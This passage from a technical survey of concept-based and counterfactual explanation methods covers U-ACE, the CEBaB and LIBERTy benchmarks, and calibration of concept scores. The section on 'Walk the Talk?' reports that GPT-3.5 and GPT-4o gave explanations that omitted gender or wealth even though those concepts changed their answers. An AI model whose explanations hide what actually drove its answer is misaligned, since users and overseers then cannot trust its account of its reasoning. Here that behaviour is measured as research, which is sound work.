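*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo et al., 2023) proposes U-ACE, which models uncertainty about how much of a concept each picture contains, whereas α-TCAV models the noise in a sensitivity. U-ACE measures a concept's importance without gradients, as the concept's weight in a linear regression that predicts a class's logit from the amounts of all the concepts.

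#### From uncertainty to a prior

The analyst supplies a list of concept words and a set of unlabelled pictures. CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space, measures the match between a picture and a word as the cosine of an angle θ. U-ACE then finds the direction in the network's own activations that best reproduces CLIP's matches across the pictures. The cosine of a second angle, α (unrelated to the α in α-TCAV), measures how good this fit is. If the fit is poor, the network may not encode the concept, or the concept may be hard to see.

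The true amount should then lie between cos(θ + α) and cos(θ − α), which gives

estimated amount m = cos θ × cos α

uncertainty s = sin θ × sin α

Suppose the match with CLIP is 0.3. If the fit drops from 0.9, which is good, to 0.5, the amount falls from 0.27 to 0.15 and the uncertainty rises from 0.42 to 0.83.

Piratla and colleagues want predictions that hardly change when the amounts move within their uncertainty. A concept with a large uncertainty must therefore have a small weight. They turn this requirement into a normal prior for each weight:

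w_k ~ N(0, λ/ε_k²)

Here ε_k is the average uncertainty of concept k over all pictures, and λ sets the overall scale. A concept with an average uncertainty of 0.83 has a prior about half as wide as one with an average uncertainty of 0.42.

Let C be a table of the estimated amounts, with a row for each concept and a column for each picture, and let Y be the list of logits. The posterior for the weights is normal, with mean and covariance

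mean = β Σ C Y

Σ⁻¹ = β C Cᵀ + diag(ε₁², ..., ε_K²)/λ

The method chooses β, the inverse of the noise variance in the logits, and λ to fit the data. With a single concept, the mean simplifies to

(sum of m × logit) / (sum of m² + ε²/(βλ))

Without the last term, this would be ordinary least squares. That term shrinks the weight towards zero, and shrinks it more when the concept is more uncertain.

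For their comparisons, Piratla and colleagues divide each weight's posterior mean by its posterior standard deviation. Applying Φ to that ratio would give the posterior probability that the weight is positive, much as Φ(S/τ) does for a sensitivity. They don't do this, and the probability would concern a regression weight, not the effect of changing the concept. They also chose their prior to keep predictions stable rather than basing it on evidence about how large concept effects usually are.

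#### What happens when irrelevant concepts are added?

Piratla and colleagues argue that a standard fit becomes less reliable as the list of concepts grows. Suppose one concept matches the output perfectly and all the others are irrelevant, but noise in their estimated directions gives them random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If all the true directions have length 1, the relevant concept gets a weight of 1, and the probability that it ranks first among K concepts is

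Φ(1/σ)^(K − 1)

When σ = 0.5, this probability falls from 79% with ten irrelevant concepts to 32% with fifty and 10% with a hundred. In the same derivation, U-ACE gives the relevant concept a weight of 1 and the irrelevant ones a weight of 0.

The derivation wrongly treats the directions as perpendicular and works out each weight separately, whereas a standard regression fits all the weights together. The relevant concept matches the output perfectly, so a weight of 1 for it and 0 for the rest leaves no error. Least squares would give that solution however many independent concepts were added, so the formula doesn't describe the standard method in this setting.

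A second derivation is more convincing. Suppose the list contains only two concepts, which are almost identical and barely related to the output. Their directions have components of 0.02 and 0.01 along the direction that determines the output, and 0.98 and 0.99 along an irrelevant one. A standard fit can still reproduce the output exactly with weights of 99 and −98, which make both concepts look extremely important. U-ACE's prior penalises such large weights and keeps both near zero.

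In an experiment with plain coloured pictures, a network separated red and green from blue and white. The concepts were four phrases, such as "red or blue", that fit both classes equally well. One standard method scored "red or blue" at −75.4 and "blue or red" at 21.9, although the phrases mean the same thing. U-ACE's scores for all four phrases were between 0 and 0.1.

#### Tests on planted tags and real photos

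Piratla and colleagues then pasted a letter, U or Z, into the corner of photos of cars and planes. They trained three networks on photos in which the U appeared on all, half or none of the cars and on the opposite share of planes. As expected, the importance of "U" for "car" fell from positive to negative across the three networks in U-ACE and the other methods, including TCAV. This is weak evidence for U-ACE because the photos used to calculate the scores had the same pattern of letters as the training photos, so a regression could find the pattern even if the network ignored the letter. Piratla and colleagues assumed that the networks used the letter and didn't measure the effect of removing it.

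U-ACE still ranked the original twelve concepts near the top when up to fifty animal names were added, while two regression methods without its prior did worse as the number of names grew. So although the derivation is flawed, the problem it describes does seem to occur in practice.

They also explained a scene classifier with 730 concepts and 50 classes. As a reference, they fitted a regression to human labels of what each picture contains. They converted all scores to ranks between 0 and 1 because the methods use different scales. The table shows the average difference in rank from the reference for the reference's top 20 concepts, and the average change in rank when the pictures come from a different collection.

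| | TCAV | O-CBM | Y-CBM | U-ACE | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the reference, ADE20K pictures | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 | – |
| Difference from the reference, Pascal pictures | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 | – |
| Change between ADE20K and Pascal | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

O-CBM and Y-CBM are the two regression methods. U-ACE does best in every row, but the last row also gives reason to doubt the reference. The network was the same for both collections, so its true use of the concepts can't have changed, yet the reference ranks moved by 0.41. A small distance from the reference therefore shows only that U-ACE reproduces a regression on human labels, which doesn't establish that it finds the concepts' real effects.

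The last test used 40 classes for which people had already noted an irrelevant feature that a classifier might use, such as a door for "doormat". U-ACE ranked the known feature in its top ten of 2,020 words for 25 classes, compared with 22 and 14 for the two regression methods. The test did not measure how many of the other words in the top ten were wrong.

U-ACE also inherits CLIP's mistakes, since its uncertainty doesn't account for CLIP misjudging a concept. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies related methods that predict a class from estimated concepts. It finds that systematic errors in automatically generated concept labels are a source of unfaithful explanations, and that a method can predict the class accurately and still be unfaithful.

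### Sign, size, ranking or probability?

| Test | What the researchers know | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, Kim and colleagues | Accuracy without captions | Ranking of two concepts and the trend across networks |
| BAM, Yang and Kim | Which networks rely more on an object | Ranking of networks |
| Bars, digits, scenes and faces, Goyal and colleagues | The exact effect, except for faces | Size |
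| Simple shapes with OpenFlamingo | The measured effect, and the intended sign | Size by correlation, and sign |
| Skin photographs | The concept each network learned to detect | Ranking of concepts |
| U-ACE, Piratla and colleagues | The cue's reliability, or human labels | Mostly ranking, with a sign change for the planted letter |

None of these experiments tests a probability. The sign test on shapes comes closest, but its 92% result is a hit rate, and testing calibration would have required a stated probability for each case. Schnoor and colleagues calculate Brier scores for α-TCAV, but against a reference estimated from data rather than the known effect of a concept.

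## How do the scores compare with known effects in language models?

Researchers can check explanations of language models against the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) described earlier, which is the model's output for a changed text minus its output for the original. Suppose a model that classifies restaurant reviews as negative, neutral or positive gives the probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for a review that praises the food and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a version that criticises it. The effect of the change is (+0.5, +0.1, −0.6). Deciding what the changed text should be is much harder than calculating this difference.

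### From templates to human edits

Feder and colleagues tested their method, CausaLM (2020), on sentences built from templates. In a sentence like "Maria feels angry", a program can replace the name without changing any other word. But such sentences are short and artificial, and few concepts can be changed by replacing a single word or phrase.

Abraham and colleagues instead used human editors to create CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews. They took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to change one of four concepts: food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, a worker might turn praise for the food into a complaint, or remove any opinion of the food, while keeping the rest of the review. Five workers then labelled each of the 15,089 texts in the resulting collection, and in 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the concept had the intended value.

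Human edits vary, however. In 176 cases, two edits started from the same review and had the same goal. Most of these pairs differed by at most one star in overall rating, but one star is more than the average increase of 0.72 stars from changing the noise level from bad to good. The effect measured on a single review can therefore depend on who edited it, although some of this variation averages out over many reviews.

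The reference is the network's response to the change, which can differ from the response of human readers. Changing the service from bad to good raised the human ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised the rating predicted by BERT, an early language model, by 1.42. An explanation of BERT that put the effect of service at 0.98 would therefore be wrong, even though it matched the human ratings.

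### Which methods came closest?

Abraham and colleagues compared each method's predicted effect with the measured one in three ways:

- Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects. It is 0 if they agree, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite.
- Norm difference compares only their lengths.
- L2 distance is the ordinary distance between them, so it depends on both direction and length.

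In the example above, the true effect (+0.5, +0.1, −0.6) has a length of 0.79. A prediction of half that effect has a cosine distance of 0, a norm difference of 0.39 and an L2 distance of 0.39. Reversing every sign in the prediction leaves the norm difference at 0.39 but raises the cosine distance to 2 and the L2 distance to 1.18.

The table shows the average errors for a BERT model that predicts one to five stars. Lower is better.

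| Method | How it estimates the effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Runs the model on another real review with the desired mix of concepts | 0.61 | 0.81 | **0.44** |
| S-Learner | Predicts the output from concept labels, then changes one label | 0.63 | **0.74** | 0.54 |
| INLP | Erases what linear classifiers can use to detect the concept | **0.59** | 0.80 | 0.73 |
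| CONEXP | Subtracts the average outputs for reviews with and without the concept value | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the model so that it no longer encodes the concept | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Uses the sensitivity along a CAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the output among a set of concept vectors | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | Subtracts two random lists of probabilities | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

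Matching was meant as a simple baseline. To estimate how the model's output would change if a review criticised the food instead of praising it, the method finds another review that criticises the food and has the same labels for service, ambiance and noise. It then subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for the match. Abraham and colleagues conclude that this baseline was the best method overall, but its lead is clear only for the size of effects. INLP did about as well on direction, and S-Learner had a lower L2 distance. Even this limited lead for a simple baseline is a poor result for the more elaborate methods.

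#### Why did TCAV do no better than chance?

TCAV's cosine distance was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models and all three versions of the rating task, the same as for random guesses. Its L2 distance looks better, but probably only because its predictions were small. If a method always predicted no effect, its L2 distance and norm difference would both equal the length of the true effect. TCAV's values of 0.82 and 0.78 are close to this pattern.

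Abraham and colleagues needed a prediction for each review, though, so they tested the sensitivities themselves, mapped to between −1 and 1 with the tanh function, rather than the usual TCAV score. They also trained the CAV for "food" to separate reviews that mention the food from reviews that don't. Praise and complaints both count as mentions, so there is no reason to expect the CAV to point towards good food or bad food.

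TCAV also predicts the same effect whichever way the concept changes. If a review doesn't mention the food, adding praise for it should raise the rating and adding a complaint should lower it, but TCAV's prediction is the same for both edits. If the two true effects are exact opposites, their cosine distances from the prediction average 1, however good the CAV is.

INLP doesn't use the direction of the change either, but this matters less because erasing an opinion of the food from a review that expresses one tends to move the output in the right direction. For example, if a review praises the food, erasing that praise should lower the rating, and so should changing it to a complaint.

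A fairer test would train the CAV on reviews of good and bad food and reverse its sign when the food gets worse. The CEBaB result shows that a CAV for whether a topic comes up poorly predicts what happens when the opinion changes, but it provides little evidence about a CAV for the opinion itself.

### Learning from changed texts

None of the methods in the table learned from pairs of original and edited reviews. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used such pairs to train a second network, the proxy, to imitate the network being explained. Given an ordinary review, the proxy learns to produce the same output as the original network. Given a review followed by a marker such as "food: negative", it learns to produce the original network's output for the edited review. After training, the proxy can predict the effect of an edit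 on a new review from the review and a marker, without an edited version.

A variant of the proxy reserves part of its activation for each concept instead of using a marker. The analyst replaces the "food" part with the same part from another review that has the desired value.

Trained on human edits, the marker version reduced the cosine distance for BERT from 0.59, the best earlier result, to 0.35, and the L2 distance from 0.74 to 0.45. Because human edits are expensive, Wu and colleagues also tried training on pairs of different reviews that matched on all but one concept. This gave a cosine distance of 0.46, still better than any earlier method. S-Learner improved only from 0.63 to 0.60 when trained on the human edits, so more data alone doesn't explain the gain. However, some of the proxy's advantage may come from learning how crowdworkers edit reviews, since crowdworkers also wrote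 the edits in the test.

Wu and colleagues also had the language model GPT-3 write the changed reviews, using human edits as examples. For a network based on the smaller model GPT-2, this gave a cosine distance of 0.40, compared with 0.37 for the marker version of the proxy. A year later, Gat and colleagues added causal information to the instructions by listing the concepts the language model had to keep fixed. Their counterfactuals became the best explanation method on CEBaB.

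A language model that does well on CEBaB may just be good at editing reviews the way people do. To tell this skill apart from accurate causal estimation, researchers need changed texts that don't come from an editor.

### Text from an explicit causal model

Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy (January 2026) to provide such texts. They wrote a causal model, a set of equations that determine each concept's value from a random number and the concepts that influence it. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, a persona (a few personal facts), and a template for the text's structure. To change a concept, they alter its value, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

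#### One change from start to finish

One of their texts is an interview with James, a 43-year-old African American licensed practical nurse who has ten years' experience and works in the psychiatric department. The change is from male to female.

1. Work out the random numbers behind the original. The equation for the department is 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Male is 1, African American is 0 and the psychiatric department is 2. A noise of 0.8 would fit, because 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2.
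2. Set gender to female, which is 0, and keep the noise.
3. Recalculate the concepts that depend on gender. The department is now 0 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, the intensive care unit. The nurse's licence and seniority also depend on gender, but here they stay in the same categories.
4. Give GPT-4o the new values with the same persona and template. It always picks the most probable next word, so the same input should produce the same text.

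The new interview is with a female intensive care nurse. Like James, she is 43 and has started to learn Spanish since turning 40. The reference effect is the explained model's output for her interview minus its output for James's.

The causal model doesn't determine every difference between the texts. The new text omits the name James and the nurse's initial training as a registered nurse, and the interviewer asks some questions in a different order. Any influence of these changes on the output becomes part of the measured effect of gender.

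#### The datasets and the error measures

LIBERTy has three datasets. From interviews with nurses, the model being explained predicts how likely the nurse is to experience violence at work. From posts to a medical forum, it predicts whether the writer has migraine, sinusitis or influenza. From job applicants' personal statements, it rates the applicant. Each test set contains 932 to 1,317 pairs of texts, and a typical text has more than 300 words.

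Toker and colleagues had 13 people check a sample. On average, they found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the personal statements. They rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly the second text could have come from the same person if one thing had been different.

The first error measure, error distance, is the average of the three distances used for CEBaB. The second, order-faithfulness, is the share of classes for which an explanation correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect. Suppose changing a nurse's age has a true effect of (−0.4, +0.1, +0.3) on the probabilities of no violence, verbal violence and physical violence, and changing the department has an effect of (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2). Subtracting the second effect from the first gives (−0.3, +0.2, +0.1). If the same subtraction for the explanation's predicted effects gives (−0.1,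 −0.1, +0.2), the signs agree for two of the three classes, so the order-faithfulness is 0.67.

Order-faithfulness doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so it suits methods whose scores aren't meant to equal an effect. An explanation that ranks the changes at random scores about 0.5 if there are no ties.

#### Matching wins again

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. The table shows averages over the models and datasets.

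| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model fine-tuned on the task | **0.34** | **0.74** |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a model without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| LLM-written counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
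| Concept erasure (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The method that came first on all three datasets fine-tunes a DeBERTa model to predict the same label as the explained model, then looks for texts with similar activations. Part of its lead may come from its resemblance to one of the models it explains. Its error distance was 0.16 when the explained model was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, 0.39 for Qwen-2.5 and 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, simpler kinds of matching were almost as good.

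LLM-written counterfactuals were the best method on CEBaB but are among the worst on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues argue that they did well on CEBaB because they edit as a human would, while LIBERTy requires effects that follow the process behind the data. This is plausible, but the comparison also favours matching, because the matched texts come from the same causal model and the same writer, GPT-4o, as the reference texts. The edits come from Gemini-1.5-Pro, which would have to guess that James, if female, would probably work in another department, though nothing in the original interview suggests this.

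Some of the low order-faithfulness may also be an artefact of ties. For Llama-3.1 on the medical posts, LLM-written counterfactuals scored 0.10. Without ties, this would mean that the method ranked effects almost exactly backwards, which is unlikely. More likely, many edits left Llama's output unchanged, so two predicted effects were equal and neither sign could match. But ties don't affect the error distance in this way, and matching also did better on that measure.

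#### How did concept vectors do?

Toker and colleagues trained CAVs and tested them with ConceptSHAP, which estimates how much each concept contributes to the model's predictive performance, rather than with the TCAV score. They checked whether ConceptSHAP ranked each dataset's concepts in the same order as their average causal effects. It ordered 44% of concept pairs correctly for the nurse interviews, 33% for the medical posts and 45% for the personal statements. The best kind of matching ordered 86%, 88% and 78% correctly.

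These scores are below the 50% expected from a random ranking, but they don't show that the concept vectors were systematically misleading. Seven concepts form only 21 pairs, so the share of pairs that a random ranking orders correctly has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. We would expect results like these if ConceptSHAP's ranking were unrelated to the causal effects. Like the CEBaB results, they are discouraging for CAVs in text, but they come from an adaptation with a different purpose from the TCAV score.

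### Are some models less sensitive to race, gender and age?

LIBERTy can also measure how strongly a model responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the output probabilities, which gives a score from 0 to 2. They then average the score over texts and concept changes. The table gives results for the nurse interviews. The last row shows how much each concept affects violence according to the equations.

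| | Gender | Race | Age | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Causal model | 1.27 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 1.23 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary language models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, and they suggest that developers trained this into them. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model they tested. It is much less sensitive to gender and age than the causal model, but more sensitive to race. On the personal statements, it is less sensitive than the causal model to all three, but also to education (0.68 versus 1.36) and certificates (0.23 versus 0.60). Llama-3.1 is barely sensitive to any concept in the interviews, including the department.

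A simpler explanation is that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o never saw the training data. They could not have learned the invented equations, so there is no reason to expect their sensitivities to match those equations.

The scores also combine a concept's own effect with the effects of everything that changes along with it. Race and gender both influence the department in these equations, and GPT-4o responds strongly to the department. GPT-4o's score of 0.72 for race could therefore come largely from changes in the nurses' departments. To measure its response to race itself, we would need pairs of interviews that differ in race but have the same department.

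### Are the effects true, or only true of synthetic text?

The reference effects are exact in the narrow sense that each is the difference between a model's outputs for two particular texts, and no human editor decides how the concept appears in those texts. Toker and colleagues acknowledge that their equations don't describe real hospitals or job markets, but argue that this doesn't matter for testing explanations, because an explanation should describe what the model does, whether the model learned a real cause or an invented one.

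That argument is weaker for the writing than for the equations. GPT-4o might describe male and female nurses in slightly different styles, even if people wouldn't. A model's response to the style would then count as an effect of gender. Toker and colleagues reply that synthetic text is increasingly realistic because language models produce a growing share of the text that other models process. They still call their counterfactuals "silver" rather than "gold".

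Simple matching is hard to beat on both benchmarks, but LLM-written counterfactuals perform very differently on the two. An analyst who wants to explain how a model responds to human writing therefore shouldn't choose a method based on LIBERTy alone.

### How uncertain is a measured effect?

So far, each effect has been a single number or list of numbers. But many chat models return only an answer, not its probability, so analysts have to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical model for this situation to find out whether language models' explanations of their answers mention the concepts that influenced those answers.

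In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 out of 100 responses. With the genders swapped and everything else unchanged, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70 out of 100. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender.

Matton and colleagues measure the effect of a change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

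effect = sum over answers of P(answer after the change) × log[P(answer after the change) / P(answer before)]

For the nursing job, the score is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. If a concept can change in several ways, the score is the average of the results.

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so random variation in the answers biases the estimate upward. Suppose that a question has three fairly common answers and a change has no effect on them. With 50 responses before the change and 50 after, the number Matton and colleagues collected, the divergence calculated directly from the counts would still average about 0.04.

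#### Sharing information between questions

To reduce this noise, Matton and colleagues fit a Bayesian hierarchical model to all the questions at once. It has two parts:

- A multinomial logistic regression describes how each change to a question shifts the log-odds of the possible answers.
- A shared prior links the sizes of these shifts for concepts in the same category, such as "identity", which includes race, gender and wealth. The directions can differ from question to question.

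If changes of identity have large effects in most questions, the statistical model assigns a higher prior probability to a large effect in the next question, so concluding that the effect is small requires stronger evidence. Stephens's method for estimating thousands of effects at once uses the same idea.

The gain depends on how similar the concepts in a category are. For a set of questions about social bias, GPT-4o first sorted the concepts into 40 categories. Matton and colleagues merged these into three, because they had only 30 questions and most categories contained too few concepts. If a model responds strongly to wealth but not to race, a single "identity" category will pull the two estimates towards each other.

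#### What do the intervals cover?

Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it. They estimate this correlation with a second hierarchical model and report 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right.

| | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
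|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

They conclude that GPT-3.5's explanations are more faithful than those of the two more advanced models. The estimates support this for both sets of questions, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is far from certain. Without the intervals, a reader might have taken the gap between 0.75 and 0.56 for a clear difference.

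Safety training may increase the measured effect of a demographic concept rather than reduce it, at least when declining to choose is one of the answers. In one of the social bias questions, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with the measurements. The model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, but when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Wealth therefore had a large effect, 0.64, although GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned it. They suggest that safety training teaches models to avoid judging people when a question mentions their social identity. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

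The intervals in the table are for faithfulness. Matton and colleagues report the effect of each concept as a single number, a divergence, which has no sign and so doesn't show which answer became more likely. The shifts in log-odds do have signs, so the same regression could give the probability that a change makes a given answer more likely. This would be a counterpart to the posterior sign probability, with random variation in the answers replacing sampling noise in the CAV. It would not account for mistakes in the edited questions, which GPT-4o also wrote. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes made errors and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

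## How could a score be calibrated against known effects?

An analyst could correct concept scores by comparing them with measured causal effects, as weather forecasters correct their forecasts by comparing them with the weather. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. Schnoor and colleagues compare their probabilities with a reference direction, which is a CAV estimated from a large set of held-out examples. The image and text benchmarks mostly test sizes and rankings. Researchers have corrected other kinds of causal scores this way, and their results show what to expect.

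### The procedure

1. Choose the event. The simplest is "adding the concept raises the class output on average". A stricter one is "adding the concept raises the class probability by at least 0.05", which excludes trivial effects.
2. Collect cases. Each case is a network, a concept and a class for which someone has measured the effect. Calculate every score by the same recipe, with the same kind of CAV and the same number of example pictures.
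3. Group the cases by score and find the share of each group in which the event holds. A plot of these shares against the scores is called a reliability diagram.
4. Fit a correction, which is a curve that turns scores into probabilities, using some of the networks.
5. Apply the curve to networks that played no part in step 4, and compare the Brier score before and after.

A class score is an expected share of photos, but steps 3 and 4 can turn it into a probability that the average effect is positive.

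The split in steps 4 and 5 has to keep all cases from one network on the same side. Otherwise the curve can fit a network's peculiarities and score better in the test because of them. New networks may still share concept pictures with the old ones, and therefore the same misleading background, so a harder test would hold out concepts as well. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used splits of this kind for scores that link pairs of genes, holding out first the genes that an experiment had altered, then the genes that might respond, then both.

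### Fitting one number

Suppose that 100 cases have scores near 0.9, and that the effect is positive in 70 of them. These numbers are invented, like all the others in the worked example. The scores are overconfident, and a lower sharpness κ can repair them. Let z be the value for which Φ(z) equals the score. For one photo's posterior sign probability, z is just the standardised sensitivity t. A score of 0.9 has z = 1.28, and the corrected score should be 0.70, so

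Φ(1.28κ) = 0.70, which gives κ = 0.52/1.28 = 0.41

The same κ turns a score of 0.99 into 0.83, 0.6 into 0.54 and 0.1 into 0.30.

This is the same operation as temperature scaling, a common correction for classifiers. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) gives its formula, in which σ is the logistic curve and logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)):

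corrected p = σ(logit(p)/T)

Dividing by the temperature T serves the same purpose as multiplying by κ, and the two methods differ only in the S-shaped curve they use. In the example, T is 2.6, which changes a score of 0.99 to 0.85, compared with 0.83 using κ.

A hundred cases give only a rough estimate of κ. The standard error of a share r among N cases is √(r(1 − r)/N). *An Evaluation Toolkit to Guide Model Selection and Cohort Definition* (2019) uses this formula to draw the uncertainty in reliability diagrams for causal models. For a share of 0.7 among 100 cases, the standard error is about 0.05. The true share could easily be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.79, so κ could be from 0.22 to 0.63. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many cases.

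### When one number is not enough

Changing κ moves scores towards 1/2 or away from it, but never across it. If the effect is positive in 52% of the cases scored 0.3, a positive κ can raise the score to almost 0.5, but not to 0.52. A score of exactly 1, which is common with ordinary TCAV, doesn't change.

Platt scaling adds a second number, which shifts the whole curve:

corrected p = σ(az + b)

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower probability. It starts from the observed shares. Wherever a share is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the shares never fall. The result is a staircase instead of a smooth curve.

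The table extends the invented example to five groups of 100 cases. The effect is positive in 57% of all 500.

| Score | Observed share | Best single κ (0.23) | Platt (a = 0.38, b = 0.30) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
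| **Brier score (original 0.285)** | | **0.244** | **0.238** | **0.237** |

The original scores do worse than answering 1/2 every time, which gets 0.25. The best κ for all five groups is lower than the 0.41 that suited the last group alone, because it also has to limit the error in the low groups. Platt scaling comes within one standard error of every observed share. Isotonic regression comes closest, but it is bound to do well on the data it was fitted to. The dip from 0.62 to 0.58 that it smooths over is probably due to chance.

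Even the corrected scores are not very informative. A forecaster who ignored them and predicted 57% for every case would have a Brier score of 0.245.

### Which correction suits a small collection of cases?

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments on classifiers. On yes-or-no problems, Platt scaling and two close relatives, which all fit smooth logistic curves, did best on average. Isotonic regression did worse than a variant that joins its steps with sloping lines, which suggests that the jumps between steps do harm. Platt scaling did well only when applied to log-odds. Applying it directly to probabilities made the forecasts of older classifiers worse. This is a reason to fit the curve for concept scores to z rather than to the score itself.

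This result doesn't always hold. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which customers will leave a phone company, found that isotonic regression worked best for four of five models. Temperature scaling failed because the scores had two peaks, which came from giving the rarer class extra weight in training. Such weighting tends to shift all the probabilities in one direction, and temperature scaling can't undo a shift because it always leaves a probability of 1/2 unchanged. Concept scores also cluster near 0 and 1 when the sampling noise is small, so adjusting κ may not be enough.

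Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it overfits more easily than Platt scaling. In *Obtaining Accurate Probabilistic Causal Inference by Post-Processing Calibration*, Jabbari, Naeini and Cooper (2017) calibrated probabilities that one variable causes another. They assumed that scientists would know the truth for only 70 to 210 pairs of variables, less than 0.02% of the total, and judged that too few for isotonic regression. They instead extended Platt scaling with a small neural network, which improved calibration in simulations. Cases with known effects are also scarce for concept scores, so Platt scaling looks like the sensible starting point.

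Because over 99% of all pairs had no causal link, Jabbari and colleagues also drew equal numbers of known pairs from each type of relation. Balancing the cases helps in fitting the curve, but it changes how common the event is, so the probabilities then need adjusting. Suppose that half of the calibration cases have a positive effect, compared with 80% of the cases an analyst will meet in practice. If scores are distributed the same way in both settings among positive cases, and likewise among negative cases, the log-odds should rise by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and a probability of 0.70 from the fitted curve becomes 0.90.

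Berta and colleagues recommend judging a correction by how much it improves the Brier score. The usual alternative is calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. This error is almost zero even for a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, if it rains on about 30% of days. It also favours staircase-like corrections when it is calculated by grouping predictions.

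### Errors of direction

A correction works from the score alone, so it gives the same probability to any two cases with the same score. Suppose 100 cases are scored 0.99, and a tilted CAV has reversed the sign in 20 of them. A good correction lowers all 100 scores to 0.80, which calibrates them but does not show which 20 are reversed. Platt scaling with a negative a could reverse the whole scale, but that would help only if most of the signs were wrong.

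To find the reversed cases, the analyst needs information that the score doesn't contain, such as whether CAVs from two picture collections agree. The results of such checks could be added as inputs to the logistic curve if there were enough cases to estimate their weights. Otherwise the analyst needs a better direction, for instance one computed from pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept.

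Errors of direction also tie a correction to the number of examples behind the CAV. A small extension of Schnoor and colleagues' model shows why. Suppose that the tilt of the average CAV adds a random error to a photo's sensitivity, with mean zero and standard deviation δ, and that the sensitivity along the true direction has a flat prior. The total error then has variance τ² + δ², so the probability that the true sensitivity is positive is

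Φ(S/√(τ² + δ²)) = Φ(κt), with κ = τ/√(τ² + δ²)

More examples shrink τ but not δ, so κ should fall. A κ of 0.41 corresponds to a δ of 2.2τ. With four times as many examples, τ halves and κ should drop to 0.22. If the observed sensitivity stays the same, its t doubles from 1.28 to 2.56, but the probability rises only from 0.70 to 0.71. An analyst who kept the old κ would report 0.85. Estimating δ from the known cases would therefore be better than carrying over a fixed κ.

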